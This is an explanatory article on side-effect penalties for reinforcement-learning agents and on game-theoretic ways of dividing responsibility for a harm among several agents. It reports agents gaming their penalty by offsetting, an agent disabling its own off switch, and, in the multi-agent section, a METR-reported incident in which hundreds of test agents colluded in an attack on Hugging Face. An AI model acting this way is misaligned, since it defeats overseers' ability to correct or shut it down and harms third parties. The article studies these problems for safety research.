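# Forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility in side-effect penalties for AI agents

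## Side-effect penalties and the two senses of responsibility

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its environment in ways its task did not call for. It is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and comes to favour the actions that lead to higher rewards. If the reward depends only on how soon the agent carries a box across a room, the trained agent will knock over a vase on the shortest path when going around it would take longer. Designers could add a penalty for breaking vases and another for breaking lamps, but they could not list every possible side effect, so they try to penalise side effects in general.

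When an AI agent is the only thing acting in its environment, the designer of a side-effect penalty has to decide what counts as a change and how heavily to weigh it. When people or other agents also act there, the designer must also decide how much to penalize the agent for changes that others helped cause. A backward-looking approach borrows from how we assign blame, identifying who contributed to the harm and dividing responsibility fairly among them. A forward-looking approach chooses the penalty, or assigns the duty, that leads to better conduct. The two approaches can produce quite different penalties for the same event.

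### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each time step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

The first term is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In the second, $d$ measures how far the resulting state deviates from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that deviation against the task. By design, the agent can still cause damage when the task reward outweighs the penalty. An agent making an omelette will break eggs because it has to and the reward for the omelette is large, but it will walk around a vase because the few steps it could save by breaking it are worth less than the penalty.

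The baseline is the state, or the conduct, with which the designer compares the actual outcome. An obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show how that choice goes wrong in company. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes equally long whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt on the way. Nobody can un-eat a meal, so the meal takes the world irreversibly away from its starting state, and an agent that pays for every such deviation does best by removing the dish. With two of the three deviation measures, that is what the agent learned. On a scale where 0 is the unwanted behaviour and 1 the best possible, it scored 0, while an agent with no penalty at all scored 0.8. The penalty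 had produced the harm. (The third measure escaped for an uninteresting reason: the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty sat at its maximum throughout and made no difference.)

Krakovna and colleagues then changed the baseline to the state that the world would have reached had the agent done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in that comparison world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering, and every penalty with this baseline came close to the best score. The baseline caused a different problem in another environment, where a belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so an intact vase continues to count as a deviation. Several versions of the agent learned to take the vase off, collect the reward and put it back, which Krakovna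 and colleagues call offsetting. To prevent this, they restarted the comparison at every step. The new baseline, which Turner and colleagues had used earlier, is the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is then penalized for each change once, when it makes it. Some effects arrive late (a vase that the agent sets on a belt is still whole a moment afterwards), so Krakovna and colleagues let both worlds run on with the agent idle and compare the two futures.

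The measure of deviation needed work as well. One common choice is unreachability, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, where $R(x; y)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more readily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. Any irreversible step pushes this measure to 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead looks at every state $z$ that the world can be in, $m$ of them in all, and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline:

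$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{z} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; z) - R(s_t; z)\big)$$

In a test where the agent has to push a box out of its way, the unreachability measure led it to push the box irreversibly into a corner, whatever the baseline. Relative reachability avoided this, as did attainable utility, a related measure that tracks changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Either of these two measures, combined with the stepwise baseline, avoided the faults in all three tests.

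The paper presents these toy worlds as a proof of concept. It tunes $\beta$ separately for each test and gives the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. It also acknowledges that exact relative reachability can't be computed in much larger environments. In a further test, using the plain inaction baseline, the agent disabled its own off switch under the versions of the penalty that count only losses, which is another way of blocking what somebody else means to do.

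"Doing nothing" is also not a neutral baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash at any moment. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seat doesn't count as a side effect. In *Did I Do That?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) describe an agent standing next to a bomb. The agent loses health if it stays put, but a comparison with staying put attributes none of the loss to the agent. They compare instead with a "normal" outcome, the average over all the actions open to the agent, which does attribute the loss to it. Their aim was to help agents explore, not to make them safe, but safety penalties also depend on a baseline, and choosing one involves a judgement about what the agent ought to have been doing.

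The basic design has lasted. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the typical baseline in this literature as one in which the agent takes no action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility and replaces the fixed weight with one the system adjusts as it runs, to guarantee a limit on how often violations occur.

### Sharing an environment

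In the sushi test, the agent should not interfere with the human, and it should clearly receive no penalty when the human eats the meal. Assigning penalties is harder when agents cause a side effect together. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers warehouse robots that carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot does no harm there, but several at once block the way for people who work in the building. Testing each robot alone would therefore never reveal the problem, so the paper's method computes one penalty for the whole team and then divides it among the robots according to blame.

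The same thing can happen between a robot and a person. A robot parks a shelf, leaving just enough room to pass, and a worker then leaves a trolley in the gap. The trolley alone would have blocked nobody, so a penalty with the inaction baseline holds the robot responsible for the entire blockage. If two robots with this penalty block a corridor together, each robot's penalty is calculated with the other's conduct held fixed. The corridor would have stayed open if either robot had done nothing, so each receives the full penalty. The designer has in effect chosen a rule for dividing responsibility, perhaps without considering the question, and under that rule the penalties add up to twice the harm.

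According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside AI evaluator METR, roughly 1,200 test agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to communicate in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined one attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together they reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, so nobody can determine an agent's part in the harm by working out what it would have done by itself.

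### Looking back and looking ahead

"Who is responsible for the corridor?" can mean "Who is at fault for this morning's blockage?" or "Whose job is it to keep the corridor clear?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between backward-looking responsibility, which goes with praise, blame and punishment, and responsibility in the sense of a person's duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child. More precisely, someone has backward-looking responsibility for an event if it is fitting for others to hold them responsible for it, and forward-looking responsibility for a state of affairs if they owe it to others to see to it that it comes about. In work on AI agents, the forward-looking sense often includes merely having the power to prevent something, with or without a duty to use it. Formal definitions in game theory make this version precise.

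People are normally held to account for a past outcome only if they were capable of acting responsibly, they had some causal connection with the outcome, and there is reason to suspect that they did wrong. Forward-looking responsibility bears on the third condition, since failing to carry out a duty can be a reason to suspect wrongdoing. A supervisor whose job was to keep a corridor clear may have to answer for a blockage even if she put none of the shelves there. Her causal connection is weak, since she only failed to step in, so she is answerable mainly because of her earlier duty.

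Backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility can also conflict. *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper about technological innovators, holds that blaming them for product failures makes them less willing to learn about the defects and to take responsibility for what comes next. This claim is about humans and may not apply to an AI agent in training. But a side-effect penalty also involves both senses, because the designer computes it from an actual or simulated outcome and imposes it only to influence what the agent does afterwards.

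### Three measures of one agent's part

Two robots, A and B, can each enter a corridor that stays open if only one of them enters but becomes impassable if both do. Both enter, and the harm is 1. Let $H(S)$ be the harm that results when the robots in group $S$ do what they actually did and the rest keep to their baseline, which here is staying outside. Then $H$ is 0 for the empty group and for either robot alone, and 1 for the pair.

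The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is the standard tool for dividing a joint gain or cost. Imagine the robots joining in one at a time, note how much harm each adds at the moment it joins, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined. With $n$ agents, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[H(S \cup \{i\}) - H(S)\big]$$

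where the sum runs over all groups that do not contain $i$ and $|S|$ is the size of the group. If A enters first it adds nothing and B adds 1; if B enters first, A adds 1. Each robot's average is 1/2. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use the same formula for blame, except that they compare what a group did with the best it could have done, not with idleness. In the corridor the two comparisons agree, since staying out is both the idle course and the harmless one. The number of groups doubles with each added agent, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian accordingly rate the method as too expensive for teams of a few hundred.

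The difference reward is simpler. Charge each agent the actual harm minus the harm had this agent alone acted by its baseline:

$$D_i = H(N) - H(N \setminus \{i\})$$

where $N$ is the group of all agents. Take A out and the harm falls from 1 to 0, so A's charge is 1, and by the same reasoning so is B's. Seen beside the Shapley value, this is the amount an agent adds when it joins last, with no averaging over the other orders. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) credits the idea to Wolpert and Tumer and states it for rewards, where it serves to tell each member of a team how much its own action mattered. An older variant, which *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) sets out, goes by the name of "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which, loosely speaking, the agent had never existed. The trouble with baselines returns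 here under another name. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that the choice of the default action, the one that replaces what the agent really did, can be problematic, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes to draw it from the agent's own experience.

The last of the three comes from the study of causation. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

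$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent decisive, and as 0 if the agent's act was no cause of the outcome at all. Their own example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote decided it, but five other voters would only have had to switch for any given vote to become decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win each of the six is decisive already, and has degree 1. So are both robots in the corridor: $k$ is 0 and each has degree 1, which, multiplied by the harm, gives a charge of 1. The difference reward agrees with the degree in the corridor and in the close election, but not in the landslide, where removing one vote changes nothing and every voter's difference is 0.

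Chockler and Halpern do not intend their degree of responsibility to measure moral responsibility, and they deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives that were open to it. They account for what the agent knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

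### Four properties of a division

Add a third robot, C, which spends the whole episode in its charging bay. The charges are then as follows.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C (parked) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Degree of responsibility × harm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

*Efficiency*, or the sum condition, requires the individual shares to add up to the total harm. The Shapley value always meets this condition. The totals for the other two exceed the harm here, but in general they can be above or below it. In the 11–0 election, the degrees sum to 11/6 and the differences to zero. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1.

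Triantafyllou and colleagues use efficiency in two senses. They call the performance a team has wasted "inefficiency", and they call a blame rule "efficient" if the blame it assigns equals that amount. The second sense is only about accounting. It doesn't cover whether the robots waste time or whether anyone could be better off, and an efficient rule may still teach the robots bad habits.

*Symmetry* requires equal shares for agents that contribute equally, meaning that either could replace the other in any group without changing the harm. A and B contribute equally, and all three measures treat them alike, but the degree of responsibility does not treat every such pair alike. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Either throw would have been enough to break the bottle, so the two contribute equally to every combination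 and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. But Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. The degree depends on what actually happened, including whose rock hit, and a list of combinations does not contain that information.

*Anonymity* is the requirement that shares not depend on names or labels. If robots A and B swap names, each machine's charge should stay the same. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* calls this condition symmetry, which makes it easy to confuse with symmetry in the sense used here, the requirement that interchangeable agents receive equal shares. Anonymity implies symmetry because swapping the labels of two interchangeable agents leaves the situation unchanged, so their shares must be equal. But a rule can be symmetric without being anonymous. For example, a rule for two robots might split the harm evenly whenever they contribute equally and otherwise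 charge everything to the one whose name comes first in the alphabet.

The *null-player property* requires a zero share for an agent that changes nothing in any combination. C is such an agent, and all three measures give it 0. If the harm were divided equally among all the robots in the building, 1/3 each, the shares would add up to the total and would not depend on the robots' names, but C would get a share for sitting in its bay. The degree of responsibility meets the requirement less reliably than the table suggests, because it depends on which alternatives the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* has an election in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both back the winner. If each voter must cast all their votes the same way, the smaller voter never affects the result and has a Shapley value of 0. The smaller voter's degree of responsibility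 is still 1/2, because the larger voter might have split the eight votes evenly, and the other three would then have decided the result.

These properties almost determine each agent's share of a harm. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and additivity (an agent's share of two separate harms is the sum of its shares of each), even if one applies these conditions only to a given game and the smaller games within it. A designer who accepts all four must therefore use the Shapley value.

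Whether to accept these properties depends on what the numbers are for. An inquiry into this morning's blockage has good reason to assign all of the harm and to treat two robots that did the same thing alike. A penalty meant to keep the corridor open tomorrow has to change what the robots do, and it is far from obvious that charging each robot 1/2 will do that better than charging each robot 1, or charging only one of them. A useful incentive may therefore not need the same properties as a fair verdict.

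## How game theory defines forward and backward responsibility

The Shapley value and the difference reward don't account for the order in which the agents acted or what each agent knew. A worker who sees a parked shelf and then leaves a trolley in the gap is in a different position from one who leaves the trolley there without seeing the shelf, even though the corridor is equally blocked in both cases.

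*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines responsibility in a way that accounts for the order in which agents act and what they know. It first defines when a group of agents is responsible for an event, using one forward-looking notion and two backward-looking ones, and then divides that responsibility among the group's members.

### The game tree

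An extensive form game is a tree that starts from a single root. Each branching point, called a state, belongs either to one player, who picks a branch, or to Nature, which represents chance and picks a branch with fixed probabilities. A path from the root to a leaf is called a play. Here each leaf has only a label for whether a certain event $E$ has happened, instead of the usual payoffs. In the corridor example, $E$ would be the blockage.

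Players may not know where in the tree they are. The states that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player has to choose the same action in all of them. If robots A and B decide at the same moment whether to enter the corridor, one of them still has to come first in the tree, say A. The two states that can follow (A has entered, A has stayed out) belong to one information set for B, so B cannot react to A's choice. Baier and colleagues also assume perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what it knew or did earlier.

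The running example has three players. Player 1 chooses between mode A and mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, Nature tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before choosing heads or tails. The event $E$ occurs when player 3's choice differs from player 2's choice in mode A, or from the coin in mode B.

The definitions determine what a group can do by treating it as one player, the coalition $C$, against everybody else. The members of $C$ pool their knowledge, so if player 2 can tell two states apart and player 3 cannot, the coalition of 2 and 3 can tell them apart.

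### One notion that looks ahead and two that look back

A coalition is *forward responsible* for $E$ if it has a strategy that avoids $E$ whatever the other players and Nature do, and no smaller group within it has such a strategy. In the example, no single player can rule out a mismatch. Players 1 and 3 can do so by having player 1 choose mode B and player 3 copy the coin. Players 2 and 3 can do so by agreeing on heads for mode A and having player 3 copy the coin in mode B. Players 1 and 2 cannot, because player 3 makes the last choice in either mode. The forward responsible coalitions are therefore {1,3} and {2,3}.

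Baier and colleagues derive individual responsibility from coalitions by giving a group the worth 1 if it contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise, then taking each player's Shapley value. Here that value is the fraction of joining orders in which the player completes a responsible coalition. Player 3 does so whenever it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Player 1 does so only in the order 3, 1, 2, and player 2 only in the order 3, 2, 1. The forward values for players 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

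A coalition has *strategic backward responsibility* for a particular play that ended in $E$ if, at some state on that play, it had a strategy guaranteed to avoid $E$ from there on, given what it knew, and no smaller group within it did. "Given what it knew" means that the strategy has to work from every state in the information set, since the coalition could not tell which of them was the real one. When players 2 and 3 mismatch in mode A, the coalitions are {1,3} and {2,3} again and the values stay at 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. When player 3 sees the coin in mode B and picks the other side, the values are 0, 0 and 1, because player 3 could have prevented the mismatch alone and knew it could.

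*Causal backward responsibility* drops the condition about knowledge. A coalition has it if a different strategy for the coalition would have avoided $E$ while the other players' strategies and Nature's actual draws stayed the same. Again, the coalition must be minimal. A player's strategy includes what the player would have done in branches that the play never reached. Suppose player 1 chooses mode A, player 2 chooses heads and player 3 chooses tails, and player 3 would have copied the coin in mode B. Each player could then have prevented the mismatch alone (player 1 by switching to mode B), and each has a value of 1/3.

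| Notion | Case | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | the whole game | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic backward | mismatch in mode A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic backward | mismatch in mode B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward | mismatch in mode A, with the strategies just described | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The second and last rows describe the same play. They differ because, under the causal notion, each player is judged as if it had known what the others would choose. Player 2 could not have known that player 3 would choose tails, but if it had known, heads would have been the wrong choice.

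Causal values depend on the agents' strategies, so they can differ even when the agents take the same actions. In another of the paper's examples, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that was already loaded. Guard 1 loads, guard 2 doesn't fire, and guard 3, who has seen this, shoots. Guard 3 has a strategic value of 1. He also has a causal value of 1 if he would have shot whatever the others did. But if he shot only because he saw guard 1 load a gun, guards 1 and 3 each have a causal value of 1/2.

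For the firing squad of ten with a single live rifle, the two backward notions match Chockler and Halpern's measures from the last section. Each marksman's strategic value is 1/10, the same as his degree of blame, because only all ten together could have been sure of sparing the prisoner. The marksman with the live bullet has a causal value of 1, the same as his degree of responsibility. The measures disagree about Suzy and Billy, who each have a causal value of 1/2 although Suzy's rock hit the bottle first and Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Baier and colleagues defend the even split with the case of two assassins who fire at the same moment, neither knowing of the other. They argue that we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. They also object that the rival theory singles Suzy out by using a hypothetical world in which Billy throws and his rock still fails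 to hit, which no agent can decide.

### How the forward and strategic notions are connected

The paper's main theorem (Theorem 3.7) connects power over the whole game with power on particular plays. In a game of perfect recall, a coalition is forward responsible for $E$ exactly when it contains a strategically backward responsible coalition on every play that ends in $E$, and no smaller coalition within it has this property.

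If a coalition can rule out $E$ from the start, then it had that power at the root of any play that ended in $E$, so the coalition or some part of it is strategically responsible there. Conversely, suppose that on every play that ends in $E$, the coalition had at some point a strategy guaranteed to avoid $E$. Each of these plays has a first information set where such a strategy was available. The coalition can act arbitrarily until it reaches one of these sets, then follow the strategy that works from there. Every path to $E$ runs through one of these sets, so this plan always avoids $E$.

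Perfect recall prevents any two of the strategies from giving conflicting instructions, which would make the plan fail. Suppose one play could pass through marked set $X$ and later through marked set $Y$. A coalition that remembers its own history knows in $Y$ whether it has been through $X$, so every play that reaches $Y$ must have already passed through $X$. But then $Y$ would not be the first way out on any play, so it would not have been marked.

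The coalition has to pool what its members remember, even if each player has a good memory. The paper shows why with a game in which an opening move leads to one of two states. Player 2 can tell which state it is, but player 3 can't, and player 3 has to act differently in each. Players 2 and 3 have a safe strategy from either state. Without pooling, they would count as strategically responsible on every bad play, yet no single strategy would cover both states, because player 3 would not know which one it was in. Pooling solves this by letting player 3 use what player 2 saw.

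This is a strong assumption for robots or software agents. Two robots without a radio link can agree on a convention beforehand, as players 2 and 3 do when they settle on heads, but neither can tell the other what it sees along the way. Many trained agents also choose their actions from the current observation alone, so they lack perfect recall even individually. Under these definitions, a team of such agents can count as knowing something that its members had no way to share.

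The theorem also does not extend from groups to the values of their members. For example, player 1 has a forward value of 1/6 and a strategic value of 0 whenever the mismatch happens in mode B.

### Four bystanders

A road accident leaves three people in need of first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another. Each sees what the earlier ones did and can either help one victim or walk past. Let $E$ be the event that at least one victim dies. Any three bystanders can save everyone and no two can, so every group of three is forward responsible and each bystander has a forward value of 1/4.

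If bystanders 1 and 3 help while 2 and 4 walk past, one victim dies. According to Baier and colleagues, bystander 4 is then the only strategically responsible coalition and has a value of 1, because she alone knew that the last victim depended on her. This conflicts with their own theorem. Bystanders 1, 2 and 3 are a forward responsible group, so they must contain a strategically responsible coalition on this play too, and bystander 4 is not one of them. The missing coalition is {2,3}, because one victim already had help when bystander 2 arrived, and 2 and 3 could together have helped the other two. With {4} and {2,3} both responsible, the strategic values for bystanders 1 to 4 are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

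So the last bystander has most of the responsibility but not all of it, and bystander 3, who helped, has as much as bystander 2, who did not. This is because the strategic notion measures what a group had the power to do, and leaves out the fact that bystander 3 did her part while others did not. The causal notion takes this into account. Suppose 2 and 4 would have walked past regardless of what the others did, and 1 and 3 would have helped regardless. Then 2 and 4 could each have saved the last victim by acting differently, so they each have a causal value of 1/2, and bystander 3 has 0.

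The paper applies the causal notion to two more cases. If bystander 1 helps and the other three would never have done so, those three have a responsibility of 1/3 each. If bystander 4 would have followed bystander 3's example, while 2 and 3 would never have helped, bystanders 1 to 4 have 0, 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 respectively. Bystander 3 has the most because bystander 4 would also have helped if she had.

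### What the values would do as penalties

Suppose a designer takes one of these values, multiplies it by a weight $\beta$ and subtracts it from each agent's reward. If $r_i(\rho)$ is what agent $i$ earns from its task on play $\rho$, the forward version gives it

$$r_i(\rho) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{resp}_{f}(i)$$

The second term does not contain $\rho$ because the forward value depends only on the game, so it reduces the agent's reward by the same amount in every play. This penalty doesn't change which strategies the agent prefers, or by how much. In the coin game, player 3's penalty would be four times player 1's, but neither would have a reason to act differently. The penalty could still matter outside the game, for example to an owner deciding whether to put another robot in the building.

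A designer could instead impose the forward value as a penalty only when the harm occurs. Every agent would then have an incentive to help avoid $E$, but the penalty still wouldn't depend on what each agent did. After the accident, all four bystanders would receive a penalty of 1/4, including the two who stopped to help.

The backward values vary with the play, so they can influence an agent's behaviour. In mode B, player 3 receives a penalty of 1 for a mismatch and none for a match, as a designer would want. But a learning agent compares plays, trying different courses of action and coming to favour whichever earns more reward. Baier and colleagues intend their values to rank the players within one play, and expressly not to be compared between plays, games or types of responsibility.

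The restriction makes sense because the values are shares of a fixed total. They add up to 1 whenever some coalition is responsible and $E$ was not impossible from the outset. Suppose a single set of wheels is enough to ruin a wet floor. A robot that crosses it alone has a causal value of 1. If three robots cross, all three would have had to stay off to save the floor, and each has a value of 1/3, even though the first robot's own conduct is the same in both cases. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for one ruined floor, but if the values were used as penalties, a robot would be penalized less for crossing with others than for crossing alone.

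The bystander example also shows another drawback of the strategic value. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) proposes as an axiom that every group must have some strategy that keeps its backward responsibility at zero whatever the others do. Bystander 3 has no such strategy. If 2 has walked past and 4 is going to do the same, 3's penalty is 1/6 if she helps and 1/3 if she doesn't. The lower penalty for helping would still encourage her to help, but she can't avoid being penalized.

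*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) examines a Montana prisoner's petition for clemency, which the governor could grant only if a board recommended it. A bill before the legislature would have let the governor decide alone. In one possible outcome, the legislature rejects the bill, the board turns down the petition, and the prisoner stays in prison. Neither the legislature nor the board could have secured his release alone, since the governor might still have refused, and the governor never got to decide. Shi applies the backward notion only to single agents and concludes that nobody is responsible in that sense, or in a second sense based on who made sure of the result. Such a gap can arise only with three or more agents.

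Assigning responsibility to coalitions fills the gap, but the resulting values would not suit a penalty. The legislature and the governor together could have freed the prisoner, and so could the board and the governor. These are the same two overlapping pairs as in the coin game, so the governor has a strategic value of 2/3 and the legislature and the board have 1/6 each. The governor would therefore receive the largest penalty, even though he had publicly supported clemency and never had the chance to make the decision.

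The causal value would assign him less responsibility. If he would have granted the petition, his value is 0, and the legislature and the board get 1/2 each. But calculating these values requires knowing what he would have done. A designer who has the AI agents' trained policies can run them in a simulation of the branch not taken, but has to guess what a human player would have done.

Chance also causes difficulty, because the forward and strategic notions require a strategy that avoids $E$ with certainty. If a robot's brakes can fail at any moment, however carefully it drives, no coalition can guarantee that there will be no collision, and after a crash every robot has a strategic value of 0. Baier and colleagues accept such "responsibility voids" as the right answer when nobody could have ensured the better outcome. But if a penalty used these notions, a reckless driver could escape it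 because its brakes had a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The causal notion is less vulnerable to this problem because it holds fixed the chance events that actually occurred in the play, so it can still assign responsibility to a reckless driver whose brakes worked.

The values may also be hard to compute. They may depend on every coalition, and no efficient general method for computing them is known. Checking whether a given coalition is responsible takes time that is only polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree itself may be enormous.

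Baier and colleagues call their account descriptive. It requires that the players can plan and act on purpose, that their actions have a causal link to the outcome, and that they could have acted otherwise. It leaves out intentions, values and norms, so Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness". A designer who uses the responsibility values as penalties adds the claim that an agent should be penalized in proportion to its share of the power to prevent the harm.

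### Planning, sanctions and repair

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defined forward and backward responsibility in much the same way two years earlier, and says more about what they are for. Forward responsibility helps with planning. An organisation that makes a group of agents responsible for something can check whether the group has the means to deliver it and whether the system would survive a fault. Backward responsibility helps with analysing what went wrong, and can justify legal liability or, in a system of artificial agents governed by norms, a sanction.

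In one example, four community leaders, N, E, W and S, can each drop a pill into a king's wine. N's pill contains 1 gram of poison and E's contains 3, while W's contains 3 grams of antidote and S's contains 5. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either left over will kill the king. All four drop their pills, leaving 4 grams of antidote, and the king dies. No leader acting alone could have guaranteed his survival. The smallest groups that could have were N and S, E and S, W and S, and N, E and W together. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 of the responsibility to S and 1/6 to each of the others.

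Where the law sets a sanction for an undesirable outcome, Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using these shares to divide it among the members of the responsible group. This determines what each member owes once the total is known, but the shares alone don't show whether the leaders would refrain from using their pills next time.

In their version, a group is backward responsible if it was forward responsible at one of the states along the way. Baier and colleagues object that this credits players with too much knowledge, because the group's strategy has to work only from the actual state and not from every state that the group might have taken for it. Take the simple coin game in which two players choose at once and lose if they differ. Written as a tree with player 1 first, it reaches a state in which player 1 has already chosen heads, and from that state player 2 could have matched. Player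 2 comes out responsible and player 1 does not, though neither knew more than the other. A penalty with this feature would fall on whichever agent the designer happened to write second. (The models in the 2019 paper allow genuinely simultaneous moves, and a designer who uses them here avoids the problem.)

Software verification, where engineers check a formal model of a system for errors, makes a similar distinction. The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) associates forward notions with the time when engineers design a system and backward notions with the time when they inspect a failure. Later work applies this distinction to transition systems, which are maps of the states a system can be in and the steps between them, and treats the states as the "players" who share the responsibility.

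*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a railway. Switch 1 sends a train to switch 2 or switch 3, and either of those can send it on to its destination or onto an unfinished line. In the forward-looking analysis, switches 2 and 3 are equally responsible. Suppose a train then goes through switch 2 and crashes. To compute backward responsibility, the method fixes each switch on the observed route at its actual setting, unless the switch belongs to the coalition being tested. Switch 2 could have prevented the crash alone. Whether switch 1 could have done so depends on where switch 3 would have sent the train, which nobody observed. On the optimistic assumption that switch 3 would have sent it to its destination, switches 1 and 2 have 1/2 each. On the pessimistic assumption that switch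 3 would have sent it onto the unfinished line, switch 1 could have prevented the crash only together with switch 3. The values for switches 1, 2 and 3 are then 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so switch 3 gets a share even though the train never reached it.

The designer of any penalty based on what would have happened must make the same choice about agents whose behavior was not observed. In this setting, the optimistic version is also much easier to compute, at least for properties of the form "this bad state never occurs". *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to requirements such as "this good state keeps recurring" and uses it to find an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

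The values rank the players only within one play, but that is enough for finding faults. An engineer who has one failure to explain wants to know where to look first, and can check the switch with a value of 2/3 before the switch with 1/6. Unlike the switches, an agent in training will change its behaviour in response to the value, so a measure that works well for repair may be a poor penalty.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a measure of backward responsibility for systems that involve chance, then includes it as a penalty in each player's payoff, alongside the ordinary reward. It computes the resulting equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A designer can use these to see which behavior would be stable if the agents cared about their share of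 responsibility. The paper assumes that the payoffs already include this share, and leaves to future work how to combine it with rewards while the agents are still learning.

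## The view that a penalty should be a fair share of the blame

The case for fair shares is strongest when a harm is redundant, meaning that it would still have occurred if any one of its contributors had stayed out. Suppose three robots enter a corridor that any two of them would block. The difference reward gives each robot no penalty, because the other two would still have blocked the corridor. The Shapley value gives each robot a penalty of 1/3. These penalties add up to the whole harm, they are equal because the robots contributed equally, and a fourth robot in its charging bay gets no penalty.

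Robots don't resent unfair penalties, so a designer needs another reason to care about fairness. Braham and van Hees argue in *Voids or Fragmentation* that holding people responsible signals that they should keep or change their conduct, so a distorted allocation sends the wrong signal as well as being unfair. The philosopher Philip Pettit adds that if a group can do harm for which no member has to answer, its members have an incentive to organise themselves in that way. The three robots show how this could happen. Under the difference reward, each can enter the corridor without a penalty as long as the other two enter, so none has a reason to stay out. Under Shapley penalties, a robot that stays out avoids a penalty of 1/3.

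### Who should pay anything

Before dividing the blame for a harm, a designer has to know which agents share it. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) sets out the three conditions that Baier and colleagues later built on: an autonomous choice, a causal link to the outcome, and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The paper's contribution is to make the second and third conditions precise for cases where many people act together.

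They determine causation with the NESS test from legal theory, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act causes a harm if it belongs to some set of actual events that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that act. Two robots were enough to block the corridor and one was not, so each of the three robots belongs to such a set. All three therefore count as causes of the redundant harm under this test, whereas none do under the difference reward.

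The third condition depends on what Braham and van Hees call avoidance potential. An action's avoidance potential is the number of combinations of other people's likely choices in which the action would not be a cause of the harm. Someone who caused the harm is responsible if a reasonable alternative had higher avoidance potential. For example, two snipers fire at the same victim, and the first was certain to fire whatever the second did. The second could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding fire, so he is responsible too.

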